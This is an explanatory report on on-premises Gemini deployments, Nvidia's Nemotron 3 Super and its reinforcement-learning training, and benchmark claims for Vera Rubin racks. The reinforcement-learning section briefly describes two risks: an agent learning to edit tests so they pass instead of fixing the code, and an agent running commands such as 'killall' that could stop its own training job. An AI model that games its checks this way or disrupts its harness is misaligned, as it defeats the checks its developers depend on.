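The page lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a "128k" version. That presumably means it can handle about 128,000 tokens at once, far fewer than the million Shirodkar advertised. The eight GPUs have a total of 1,128 GB of memory, which must hold the model and all its users' context.

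### From the first announcement to December 2026

The table shows how the two versions developed.

| Date | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Google promises a preview of Gemini on Distributed Cloud for the third quarter | Same announcement |
| 27 August 2025 | Google announces the preview | General availability |
| 22 April 2026 | Preview of the latest Gemini Flash models on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | Gemini already supported |
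| Late October 2026 | No new release stage announced | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Blackwell Ultra servers become generally available |

SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) gives the August 2025 date. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) put the public preview of the connected version a week later, on 3 September.

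Blackwell was part of the plan from the start. Shirodkar wrote that Gemini would run on Nvidia Blackwell systems and quoted Justin Boitano of Nvidia, who named the DGX B200 and HGX B200 servers sold by Dell. Google wrote in its post for the August release that the platform used both Hopper (the H200's generation) and Blackwell GPUs and offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The April 2026 preview therefore added less than the joint announcement suggested, mainly newer Flash models on HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers. Sambi didn't mention the larger Pro models.

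In August 2026, four months after the preview began, Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* still told connected customers to buy the H200 server and didn't list a Blackwell one. Perhaps Google gave preview customers a separate parts list.

The air-gapped version made more progress. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 30 October that Gemini 3.5 Flash and the HGX B300 were generally available on it. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU in the HGX B300 has about twice as much memory as an H200, so one server can hold a larger model or serve more people.

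Google also released a preview of a Gemini search tool for air-gapped sites. It finds relevant documents, recordings or videos in the customer's files and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. The index and the conversations stay on the site. Under Google's standard terms for air-gapped previews, customers should not use them with personal or regulated data unless Google says otherwise in writing, so many of the intended users will have to wait for the full release.

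### Why Google uses Nvidia GPUs here

Google trains and serves Gemini on its own TPUs, but neither Shirodkar nor Sambi explained why the company chose Nvidia's chips for customers' sites. Nvidia attributed the product to Blackwell's "unique combination" of speed and confidential computing, but that can't be the whole reason, because the connected version also runs in confidential VMs on the older H200.

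Unlike the H200, Blackwell can encrypt data moving between GPUs. This matters more when the person with physical access to the server might want to copy the model.

Availability is probably another reason. Shirodkar wrote that customers could buy the Blackwell systems through Google or their usual suppliers, and many companies already know how to maintain Nvidia servers. The machines can also run open models from other developers.

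Google's new TPU 8tx also offers confidential inference and fine-tuning for regulated industries, according to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), a monthly summary from Google. This makes Nvidia's security argument weaker than it was in 2025.

### Protecting prompts from Google and weights from the customer

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents confidential VMs as a way to prevent Google from seeing the customer's prompts and the customer from copying Gemini's weights. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without paying or give it to a competitor.

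In Google's public cloud, the customer uses attestation to check a machine before trusting it with secrets. At a connected site, Google also uses it to check repeatedly, over the internet, that the customer's server is running the approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the confidential VMs shut down until the connection is restored.

This arrangement protects Google better than it protects the customer. The encryption keeps out whoever operates the server, which here is largely the customer. Nvidia promised in April that infrastructure operators couldn't see prompts, but at a connected site this mainly means the customer's own technicians can't see them. The software that Google wrote to run inside the VM can still read the prompts. The customer can't freely inspect that software while it runs, because doing so could expose the weights.

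Customers who want to keep prompts from Google have to rely mostly on Google's promises and their own firewall. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can keep all their data on their premises. But the firewall has to let the server contact Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service". In other Gemini products, "recitation" means output that closely repeats existing text. Google's installation requirements don't explain what data this service receives, so a bank or hospital should ask Google before installing the system. The connection is encrypted, so a customer can measure how much data leaves but can't easily read it.

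An air-gapped site solves the customer's problem much more convincingly, because prompts have no route to Google. But Google also loses its regular check on the machine, so it relies more on the contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the customer must:

- let only a reasonable number of named people handle the software and models, and only if they need to;
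- keep the hardware in secured rooms, with surveillance of the building and rules for escorting visitors;
- control the use of external storage devices and keep access logs;
- report any breach to Google promptly and help investigate it.

Google can immediately suspend a customer's right to use the models if the customer breaks these rules. The terms also ban reverse engineering and using Gemini's output to build a similar model.

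Google has good reason to ask for physical security, because an organisation that hosts the server could get the physical access that the TEE.fail attack needs. It might then be able to forge an attestation report and get Google to trust an unprotected machine with the weights. Most governments and banks would have too much to lose by trying this, so the greater danger is probably a spy or a dishonest employee.

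### Who uses it

Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* names three Singapore government agencies among the first users of the air-gapped version: GovTech, which builds public digital services; HTX, which develops technology for the police and other security services; and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), which works on national security. CSIT told Google that it had helped plan the product and test its deployment.

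Google's August 2025 post also quotes the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the cloud and security company Liquid C2. Most of these customers described what they hoped to do, so their statements are weak evidence of how well the system works. Samsung SDS, the technology services arm of the Samsung group, was more definite in April 2026. Its chief executive said, without giving figures, that running Gemini locally had "significantly improved" its manufacturing, where the model analyses sensor data to predict faults and check quality.

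Smaller organisations without their own data centre can also use Gemini on Distributed Cloud. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* reports that Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers both versions at its sites. These customers avoid Google's public cloud but have to trust Cirrascale with the hardware.

The air-gapped terms also prohibit using generative AI for clinical purposes or in place of professional medical advice. A hospital could use Gemini to schedule appointments or do other office work, but not to help diagnose a patient.

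### Updates and ageing models

An air-gapped site can't download updates from Google, so someone has to bring them in. Customers who run their own sites must install each release within 30 days of Google's notice. That may be difficult for a military or intelligence agency that tests all new software before it enters a secret network. Google accepts no liability for harm caused by a missed update, and it can stop maintaining any piece of software with a year's notice.

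Air-gapped customers also get the models later than cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives 19 May 2026 as the model's release date in the public cloud, more than five months before Google announced general availability for air-gapped customers. Google had already added Gemini 3.8 Flash to its cloud by September. *2026年10月版「Google AI Updates」最新AIニュース* (石井, 2026) reports that Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available in October and announced the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. Air-gapped customers got 3.5 Flash in the same month that cloud customers got Gemini 4 Argon.

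Google may retire 3.5 Flash from its public agent platform as early as May 2027, seven months after the air-gapped release. This date doesn't necessarily apply to air-gapped sites, where some customers may prefer to keep a model they have already tested.

A five-month delay matters little for summarising documents or checking products on a production line, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where models improved quickly during 2026 and an attacker may have a newer model than the agency defending its network.

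### American law and European customers

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored, including in Europe. If a European ministry runs its own air-gapped site, Google should have little or nothing to hand over. The protection is weaker if Google's staff operate the site, because they may have access to the data.

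The US government could also order Google to stop serving a customer. An air-gapped system could then keep running for some time without updates or repairs, while a connected one would stop half an hour after Google ended the attestation checks. European governments that worry about sanctions or a trade dispute therefore have a strong reason to choose the air-gapped version.

At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Google announced that it also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate cloud that local partners operate. LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026) names the French defence company Thales and its subsidiary S3NS among Google's European partners.

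*Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that a partner could keep the service running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and could block updates in an emergency. Customers or partners can also store their main encryption keys outside Google's systems. A year would give a government time to move to another supplier, although the model would age in the meantime.

Google hasn't given a launch date for Gemini on this service. It also warned partners that deployments in countries with strict rules, such as France, will need separate approval, so partners can't promise customers that existing certificates will cover Gemini.

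Microsoft and Mistral also offer disconnected private clouds in Europe. Google had an early lead over Microsoft in offering its best models on-premises. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had no on-premises version, and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't support on-premises use of their latest models either. Like Google, Microsoft is subject to American law, so it faces the same doubts.

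Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models. A customer can keep a copy of these models that no supplier can switch off, and doesn't have to protect the weights from its own staff. Google also supports Mistral's models on air-gapped sites, so customers can use models from both companies.

Gemini also differs from open models in who owns the fine-tuned model. When a customer fine-tunes Gemini on its own data, only that customer may use the fine-tuned model, but Google owns the rights to it, and government customers must delete it when their contract ends. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a rival offer for American government agencies, based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The agencies can train these models on their own isolated systems and keep the resulting weights.

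## Nemotron models and reinforcement learning on Google's agent platform

Companies that use Google's public cloud can also train Nvidia's open Nemotron models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and keep the weights. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, uses other software to carry it out (a "tool call"), reads the result and continues until it finishes the task.

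### What became of Vertex AI

Vertex AI was Google Cloud's general service for training and running AI models. Google made it part of Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, and Virtualization Review reported that future Vertex AI features would appear only there. Most Vertex AI functions continued under new names. For example, Vertex AI Agent Engine, which runs customers' agents, became Agent Runtime. According to Google Cloud, an agent can now work on a task for up to seven days and have its own identity for signing in to other systems.

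Customers choose from more than 200 models in the platform's catalogue, Model Garden, including Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Nemotron 3 Super. They can run open models such as Nemotron on machines they rent on the platform, or take them to another cloud.

In July 2026, Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would shut down 16 of the open models it hosted, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Customers who depended on one of them could run the same weights elsewhere, which they couldn't do with a retired Gemini model.

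Nemotron lacks some of the features available for Gemini. A new request log, which Google announced on 30 October 2026, covers only Gemini and Claude. Google's tool for checking an agent's proposed tool calls against rules written in plain English worked only with Gemini until 26 October, when Google extended it to other models, including those that customers host themselves.

### How Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Super

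Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 120.6 billion parameters and uses 12.7 billion of them for each token. The model can handle up to a million tokens of context.

The model has 88 layers of three kinds. Most of the layers that process earlier text use a design called Mamba, which condenses that text into a fixed-size block of numbers instead of a growing key-value cache. Nvidia kept a few attention layers because they can look up exact details that the condensed version may lose. Each attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so at one byte per number, a million tokens take up about half a gigabyte per layer.

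Each of the remaining layers has 512 experts, and each token passes through 22 of them. The model first compresses the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. This makes each expert a quarter of the size and means GPUs exchange a quarter as much data for each expert used. Nvidia used the saving to add more experts and send each token to more of them.

The model also speeds up its output by predicting several tokens ahead. In a test with seven predicted tokens at a time, each pass yielded 3.45 tokens on average, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1.

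Nvidia did most of the main training in NVFP4, its four-bit number format. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so NVFP4 stores a scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers. The software multiplies each number by its block's factor, which lets different blocks represent very large or very small values. Each factor takes one byte, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

Some parts of the released four-bit model use more precise formats, and Nvidia limited the average to 4.75 bits per parameter for the parts it compressed. At that average, the whole model is about 72 GB and would fit on one B200, as it did in Asad and Grunseid's confidential computing tests. Each token requires reading about 7.5 GB of weights, so the B200's memory bandwidth would allow at most about 1,070 tokens a second for one user without speculative decoding. A model that used all 120.6 billion parameters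 for every token would be limited to about 110 tokens a second.

The training data totaled 25 trillion tokens. The first 20 trillion covered a wide range of web pages, code, mathematics and other text, and the last five trillion came mainly from better sources such as Wikipedia. Nvidia then trained the model on more than seven million example conversations and tasks, many of them generated by other companies' open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

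Nvidia published the training recipe, much of the training data, and the weights in several formats. It calls the release open source in the technical report but doesn't set out the licence terms there, so a company should check the licence on the files before building a product.

### Nemotron among other open models

*Nemotron 3 Super* compares the model with two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

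| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.7 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, no tools) | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-Bench with OpenHands (fixing real software) | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| Terminal Bench Core 2.0 (working in a command line) | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
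| TauBench V2, average (customer service) | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| RULER (finding information in a million tokens) | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |

Qwen scored higher than Nemotron on 18 of the 25 tests for which Nvidia gives both scores, though Nvidia calls Nemotron's accuracy "comparable". Nemotron's advantage is speed. On B200 GPUs, with long answers, Nvidia measured its throughput at up to 2.2 times that of GPT-OSS and 7.5 times that of Qwen.

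The second ratio depends partly on the number format, because Nvidia ran Qwen in 16 bits. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its technical report on the next version, Nvidia found that the new model ran 2.43 times as fast in four-bit form as in 16-bit form in a test of agent work. Nvidia also reports there that the new model ran 2.34 times as fast as the same Qwen model. This smaller lead isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the workloads differ, but it is probably a better guide for someone running agents.

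Nemotron 3.5 Super replaced the April model in October 2026. It has about the same number of parameters and can also process images and video. It solves 51.8% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, outscoring Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia lists at 550 billion parameters. Nvidia also measured its throughput at 1.9 times that of the newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

By late 2026, Nemotron 3 Super was an older, mid-sized model whose main attraction was speed. The most capable open models were Chinese, and Google had added several to its platform, including Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in August and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October. Google's release notes from 22 April to 23 November list no new Nvidia model.

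### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task itself and learns from the score, so the developer needs a way to check answers but doesn't have to write them. Nvidia used it to teach Nemotron 3 Super to fix software:

1. The training software gives the model a real bug report and a copy of the program, in a container that keeps the work separate from other files.
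2. The model makes several attempts. In each one it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker runs the program's tests on each result and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
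5. The updated model starts on new tasks.

Nvidia used a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, for step 4. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

**A = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards**

*A* is the attempt's "advantage". If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

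| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage | Effect on the attempt's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | More likely |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | More likely |

The software then changes the weights, θ, by a small step in the direction that increases *J*:

**new θ = θ + η × gradient of J**

**J = average over attempts and tokens of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)**

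Here η sets the size of the step, and ρ is the token's probability under the changing weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The "clip" function keeps ρ within a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2 (ε = 0.2). If the model gave a token a probability of 30%, raising it above 36% in attempt 1 brings no further gain in *J*, and neither does lowering it below 24% in attempt 2. This stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. Some versions also subtract a penalty if the model drifts far from its starting point.

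A rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Nvidia therefore removed tasks that the model already solved every time.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it discourages even the sensible steps in a failed attempt. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

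### Why slow attempts leave chips idle

For each update in the main stage of reinforcement learning, Nvidia had the model attempt 256 tasks 16 times each, for a total of 4,096 attempts. Nvidia eventually allowed up to about 64,000 tokens per attempt, so one update could require about 260 million tokens. A step of the model's initial training used 25 million tokens, which the GPUs could process in parallel because the text already existed. During an attempt, the model has to write the text a few tokens at a time.

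The attempts also take different amounts of time. One agent may fix a bug in a minute, while another repeatedly runs a slow test program. If the average attempt takes five minutes, the slowest takes 20, and the GPUs have no other work after finishing their attempts, they are idle for about three quarters of the generating phase.

Patil and Liang's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning on Google Cloud using NVIDIA NeMo RL* describes two ways to divide reinforcement learning work among GPUs. The same GPUs can alternate between generating attempts and training on them. Data then passes quickly between the two steps, but every GPU may have to wait for the slowest attempt. Alternatively, one group of GPUs can generate attempts while another trains, so the two jobs overlap. The training group may then run out of finished attempts, or wait for data and weights to cross the network.

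At two bytes per parameter, Nemotron 3 Super's updated weights take up about 241 GB. A single A4X Max GPU could receive them over the network in about 2.4 seconds. For a model of this size, slow attempts are therefore probably a bigger problem than moving the weights.

Nvidia used separate groups of GPUs to generate attempts and to train Nemotron 3 Super. The generating GPUs received new weights while attempts were still in progress, so different versions of the model could write the beginning and end of one attempt. Old attempts are a poorer guide to what the current model would do, so Nvidia allowed the generating GPUs to be at most one update behind. It also trained on the software tasks in a separate stage because they were much slower than the others.

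Using more GPUs caused other failures. At around 1,000 GPUs, some hardware faults forced Nvidia to restart the whole job. The job also crashed when programs on the same server tried to claim the same network port. The agents' containers shared memory and running programs with the rest of the server, so an agent that ran a command such as "killall" could have stopped the training job. Nvidia blocked such commands and added a program that stopped agents from using too much memory.

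### What the managed service does

NeMo RL is Nvidia's open-source software for running this loop. It includes the GRPO and PPO algorithms, starts the attempts, sends the results to the training program and distributes the new weights. A companion program, NeMo Gym, provides the tasks and checkers.

Before April, Google customers could use NeMo RL, but they had to do much of the setup themselves. Patil and Liang published recipes for two small models, one of which used 32 GPUs. Customers had to create a cluster, install software to divide up the work, configure it and then submit the job.

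Nvidia said the managed service automates three parts of this. Neither company has published details of how it works, but Google's documentation for the underlying training clusters gives some idea.

The customer would no longer have to work out how many GPUs the job needs, which is hard because generating attempts and training on them have to keep pace with each other. If generating a batch takes three times as much GPU time as training on it, a 64-GPU cluster should use about 48 GPUs for generating and 16 for training. The right split changes if the attempts get longer, as they did when Nvidia raised Nemotron's limit from 49,000 tokens to 64,000.

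**Failure recovery.** Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training clusters overview* describes automatic checks for memory errors, full disks and machines that run slowly or calculate incorrectly. The service can restart or replace a faulty machine and resume the job from its last saved state.

The clusters use Slurm, a common open-source program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Google says a customer can go from reserving machines to full-scale training within hours.

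The customer still has to supply the tasks and the checker, and a bad checker can ruin the result. If an agent can pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, reinforcement learning will teach it to edit the tests.

Customers have to contact Google's sales staff for access to the clusters. As of 23 November, Google's release notes had not mentioned the service built on NeMo RL. Google has been much clearer about reinforcement learning for its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A public preview began on 15 June, and since September customers have been able to set up jobs and test their scoring rules in the Google Cloud console.

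This may explain why Nvidia and Google described the new service differently in April. Customers of the Gemini version supply examples and a scoring rule but don't manage a cluster. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that Google charges for the training phase by the token.

Google also has a version that customers can run themselves. InfoQ's *Google OpenRL is an Experimental Self-hosted API for LLM Post-Training Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this open-source project, which runs on a customer's own cluster and separates the research code from the underlying infrastructure. Another alternative is Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab that runs partly on Google's Nvidia machines.

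### CrowdStrike and the evidence of benefit

The main customer example is CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that uses Nvidia's tools to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune Nemotron and other open models for security work. The training runs on Google's managed clusters with Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia wrote that this makes it faster to detect, investigate and respond to attacks.

Neither company published a measurement to support this. Google Cloud said a conference session on the project would cover lessons and best practices, but its description gave no results. A useful test would compare the tuned model with the original Nemotron and with Gemini on missed attacks, false alarms and cost.

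The case also provides little information about the new reinforcement learning service. Nvidia named three of the tools CrowdStrike uses, and NeMo RL isn't among them. Both accounts describe CrowdStrike's work as fine-tuning, which doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning.

Nvidia's research provides better evidence that specialised training can help. While developing Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia continued training the model on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them chosen to improve its performance in Indian languages. Scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and Nvidia found no decline in the English tests it ran. But few companies could afford to train on that much text.

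Training a model for one job can also make it worse at others. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super by reinforcement learning on a single type of task, the model's scores on other tests fell sharply. Training on all 21 types at once avoided this. A security company that trains a model only to spot attacks should check that it can still write a clear report and follow ordinary instructions.

### Who gains from free models

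Nvidia gives away the Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. It advertises that developers can run the models on any of its GPUs, in anything from small devices to data centres. Every company that trains its own version needs GPU time, and needs more once employees or customers start using it. Free models also give these companies a reason to learn NeMo and Nvidia's other software, which may make them more likely to buy its next chips.

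Google gains because customers who want an open model can rent machines from it instead of going to another cloud. They are also likely to store their data with Google and use its other tools for agents.

Both arrangements can make customers more dependent on one supplier. Nvidia designed much of Nemotron 3 Super around Blackwell, which has circuits for NVFP4. Blackwell also has an instruction for rounding numbers up or down at random, which Nvidia uses when it stores the Mamba layers' condensed text in 16 bits. In tests on an early version, ordinary rounding made the model's answers to one set of coding problems up to 40% longer. Other chips would need to do the random rounding in software or store the numbers differently, and either could slow the model.

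A company that tunes Nemotron can leave Google more easily than it can leave Nvidia. Microsoft offers Nemotron 3 Super on its own platform, and the model runs on common open-source programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp. The company could move its tuned weights to another cloud in a day, although moving its data and rebuilding the connections to its other systems would take longer. To leave Nvidia, it could adapt the 16-bit weights to another maker's chips, but it would lose much of the speed that made Nemotron attractive. A company that tunes Gemini doesn't need to buy Nvidia chips, but it can't take the tuned model away from Google.

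## The tenfold efficiency claim and the measurements of July 2026

In April, Nvidia claimed that A5X would cut the cost of inference per token by up to ten times and produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt, compared with "the prior generation". A machine can produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt without cutting the cost per token as much, because a more efficient rack may also cost more to buy.

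### Which machine Nvidia used for comparison

"The prior generation" could mean either of two Blackwell racks, GB200 NVL72 or the newer GB300. In July, Nvidia repeated the claim for A5X without naming the older machine, but elsewhere in the same series of posts it gave the same tenfold figures relative to GB200 NVL72. A4X Max, Google's latest Nvidia machine in April, already had GB300 racks, so a customer moving from it to A5X can't assume a tenfold gain.

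According to footnotes on Nvidia's product page, both figures are for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, handling requests with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Nvidia's datasheet plots the energy figure at speeds from 50 to 450 tokens a second for each user. It marks a tenfold gap between the two racks but does not give the speed at which it occurs. The cost chart covers response times of 20 to 40 seconds. If that is the time for a whole 8,000-token answer, the speeds are roughly 200 to 400 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

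Nvidia doesn't state the number format for these charts. It also calls a smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs ten times as productive as its predecessor, and for that comparison it states that it assumed sparse four-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for Blackwell. If Nvidia did the same for the rack, some of the tenfold gain would depend on sparse arithmetic, which skips part of the work.

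### CoreWeave's test

In July 2026 CoreWeave published the first performance measurements of a working Vera Rubin rack. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a Vera Rubin NVL72 and a GB200 NVL72. At the same speed per user, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as GB200.

CoreWeave disclosed these settings, which it says it used on both machines:

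- four-bit arithmetic in Nvidia's NVFP4 format;
- multi-token prediction (guessing several tokens ahead);
- experts spread over many GPUs;
- separate groups of GPUs for reading prompts ("prefill") and writing answers ("decode");
- two Nvidia programs, TensorRT-LLM to run the model and Dynamo to divide up the requests.

It didn't state the speed per user, the length of the prompts and answers, the age of the GB200 results or the cost of either machine. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), supplied most of the missing details. The tenfold gap occurred at about 150 tokens a second per user. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up turns. CoreWeave counted only the output tokens but included the power of the GPUs that read the prompts. The Vera Rubin rack was a pre-production sample from Dell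 and was not networked to other racks.

The GB200 results dated from 2025, which matters more than any other setting. SiliconANGLE reported that better software had raised GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Ibarra and colleagues accept that comparing against old results is fair in one sense, because engineers had barely started tuning their software for Vera Rubin, so both racks were at a similar stage. But someone choosing a machine in July 2026 could run the newer software on GB200 too, so a tenfold advantage over the 2025 results was out of date for that buyer.

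Other choices probably worked against Vera Rubin. DeepSeek-R1 is small compared with the largest models of 2026, and short requests make little use of Rubin's faster memory. Ibarra and colleagues also found no sign that CoreWeave used the sparse shortcut. Because the model fits in one rack, the lack of an outside network shouldn't affect the comparison much, and results for A5X should be similar even though Google uses a different network.

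### Why the gain depends on response speed

An operator can use the same rack to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. SemiAnalysis measured how much GB200's total throughput falls as each user's speed rises, using recent versions of Kimi K2 with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
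| 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.70 |

Generating output 2.2 times as fast for each user cuts the GPU's total output to about a twelfth. When the two are charted, each machine's throughput per megawatt therefore falls as speed per user rises. The curve ends at the machine's top speed, so a faster machine's curve extends further to the right.

A simple model shows how this can turn a moderate hardware gain into a large one. Suppose that each pass through the model takes *a* seconds however many users there are, mainly to read the weights, plus *b* seconds for each user's context. With *n* users, each gets *s* = 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* × *n*) tokens a second. Solving for *n* and multiplying by *s* gives the GPU's total output at a required speed:

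**total tokens per second = (1 − a × s) ÷ b**

Let the old GPU have *a* = 4.8 milliseconds and *b* = 0.24 milliseconds. The new GPU divides both times by 2.4, the ratio of Rubin's memory speed to Blackwell's. It also uses 1.6 times as much power, which is roughly the ratio of the 230 kW that Hashrate Index gives as the higher setting for a Vera Rubin rack to the 140 kW that Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives for a GB300 rack.

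| Tokens per second for each user | Old GPU, total | New GPU, total | Gain per GPU | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,167 | 9,000 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 2,167 | 8,000 | 3.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 150 | 1,167 | 7,000 | 6.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 190 | 367 | 6,200 | 16.9 times | 10.6 times |

At 190 tokens a second, the old GPU spends nearly all of its time reading weights and has room for only about two users, compared with about 33 on the new one. The new GPU produces ten times as much per megawatt at that speed, although nothing in it is ten times better. Above 208 tokens a second, the old GPU can't serve anyone, so the ratio is undefined.

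Real curves are less regular, because engineers divide the model among the GPUs differently at each speed. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Vera Rubin results with their own Blackwell measurements, counting power the same way. The table gives Vera Rubin's gain in output tokens per megawatt.

| Tokens per second for each user | Over GB200 with 2025 software | Over GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
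| Low speeds | Under 3 times | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 times |

The opening summary of their article gives 5.4 times as the gain over current GB200 racks, but the detailed analysis shows that this is the gain over GB300 at 300 tokens a second. They discount the figure because GB300 can barely run the model that fast. A more typical gain over GB300 is two to four times.

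They also note that 150 tokens a second was about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that AI companies then sold for their best models. Most users got slower output, and at those speeds Vera Rubin's advantage was much smaller. At 350 tokens a second, only Vera Rubin could run DeepSeek-R1. A company that wants to sell very fast answers therefore has more to gain from Vera Rubin than one running an ordinary chatbot.

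### Larger gains in later tests

By mid-2026, much of the demand came from agents, so testing DeepSeek-R1 with short requests was outdated. SemiAnalysis built a newer test, AgentX, from recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. It replays each session step by step, including the growing context and the pauses while the agent uses other software.

In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported results from this test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and larger model. Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300, at up to 35 times lower cost. The energy figure applies at 160 tokens a second per user, according to a technical post by Nvidia. Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis hadn't yet reviewed the results.

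In the same technical post, GB300 outperformed the older H200 by up to 15 times per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and by about 80 times with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A single ratio between two generations of chips means little unless the model and speed are specified.

vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for serving models, published early results with Nvidia and Red Hat in October. In AgentX, each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack produced 7.8 times as many tokens as one in GB200 at the same speed per user. This figure is per GPU, so the gain per megawatt is smaller. If a Vera Rubin rack needs 1.8 times as much power as a GB200 rack, it is about 4.4 times.

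The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf, a family of standard benchmarks whose results other companies can check. According to Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, Vera Rubin first appeared in the September 2026 inference round. The vLLM project reports that Vera Rubin reached up to 3.7 times GB300's throughput in MLPerf on a model that handles images as well as text.

The best evidence for a tenfold gain came in November from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that uses coding and office tasks with long contexts. Nvidia (2026) published the figures for Kimi K3 at a minimum speed of 50 tokens a second per user.

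| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Tokens per second in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Vera Rubin's gain over the newer Blackwell rack, the GB300, is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. MLCommons had verified the GB300 results, but Vera Rubin's were still provisional.

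This benchmark measures speed differently from CoreWeave's, so fifty tokens a second is not as slow as it sounds. It divides the output tokens by the total time from sending the request to the end of the answer, including the wait for the first token. If a 500-token answer starts after five seconds and takes another five to write, its speed is 100 tokens a second by the usual measure and 50 by this one. The wait is longer for agents because their prompts are long.

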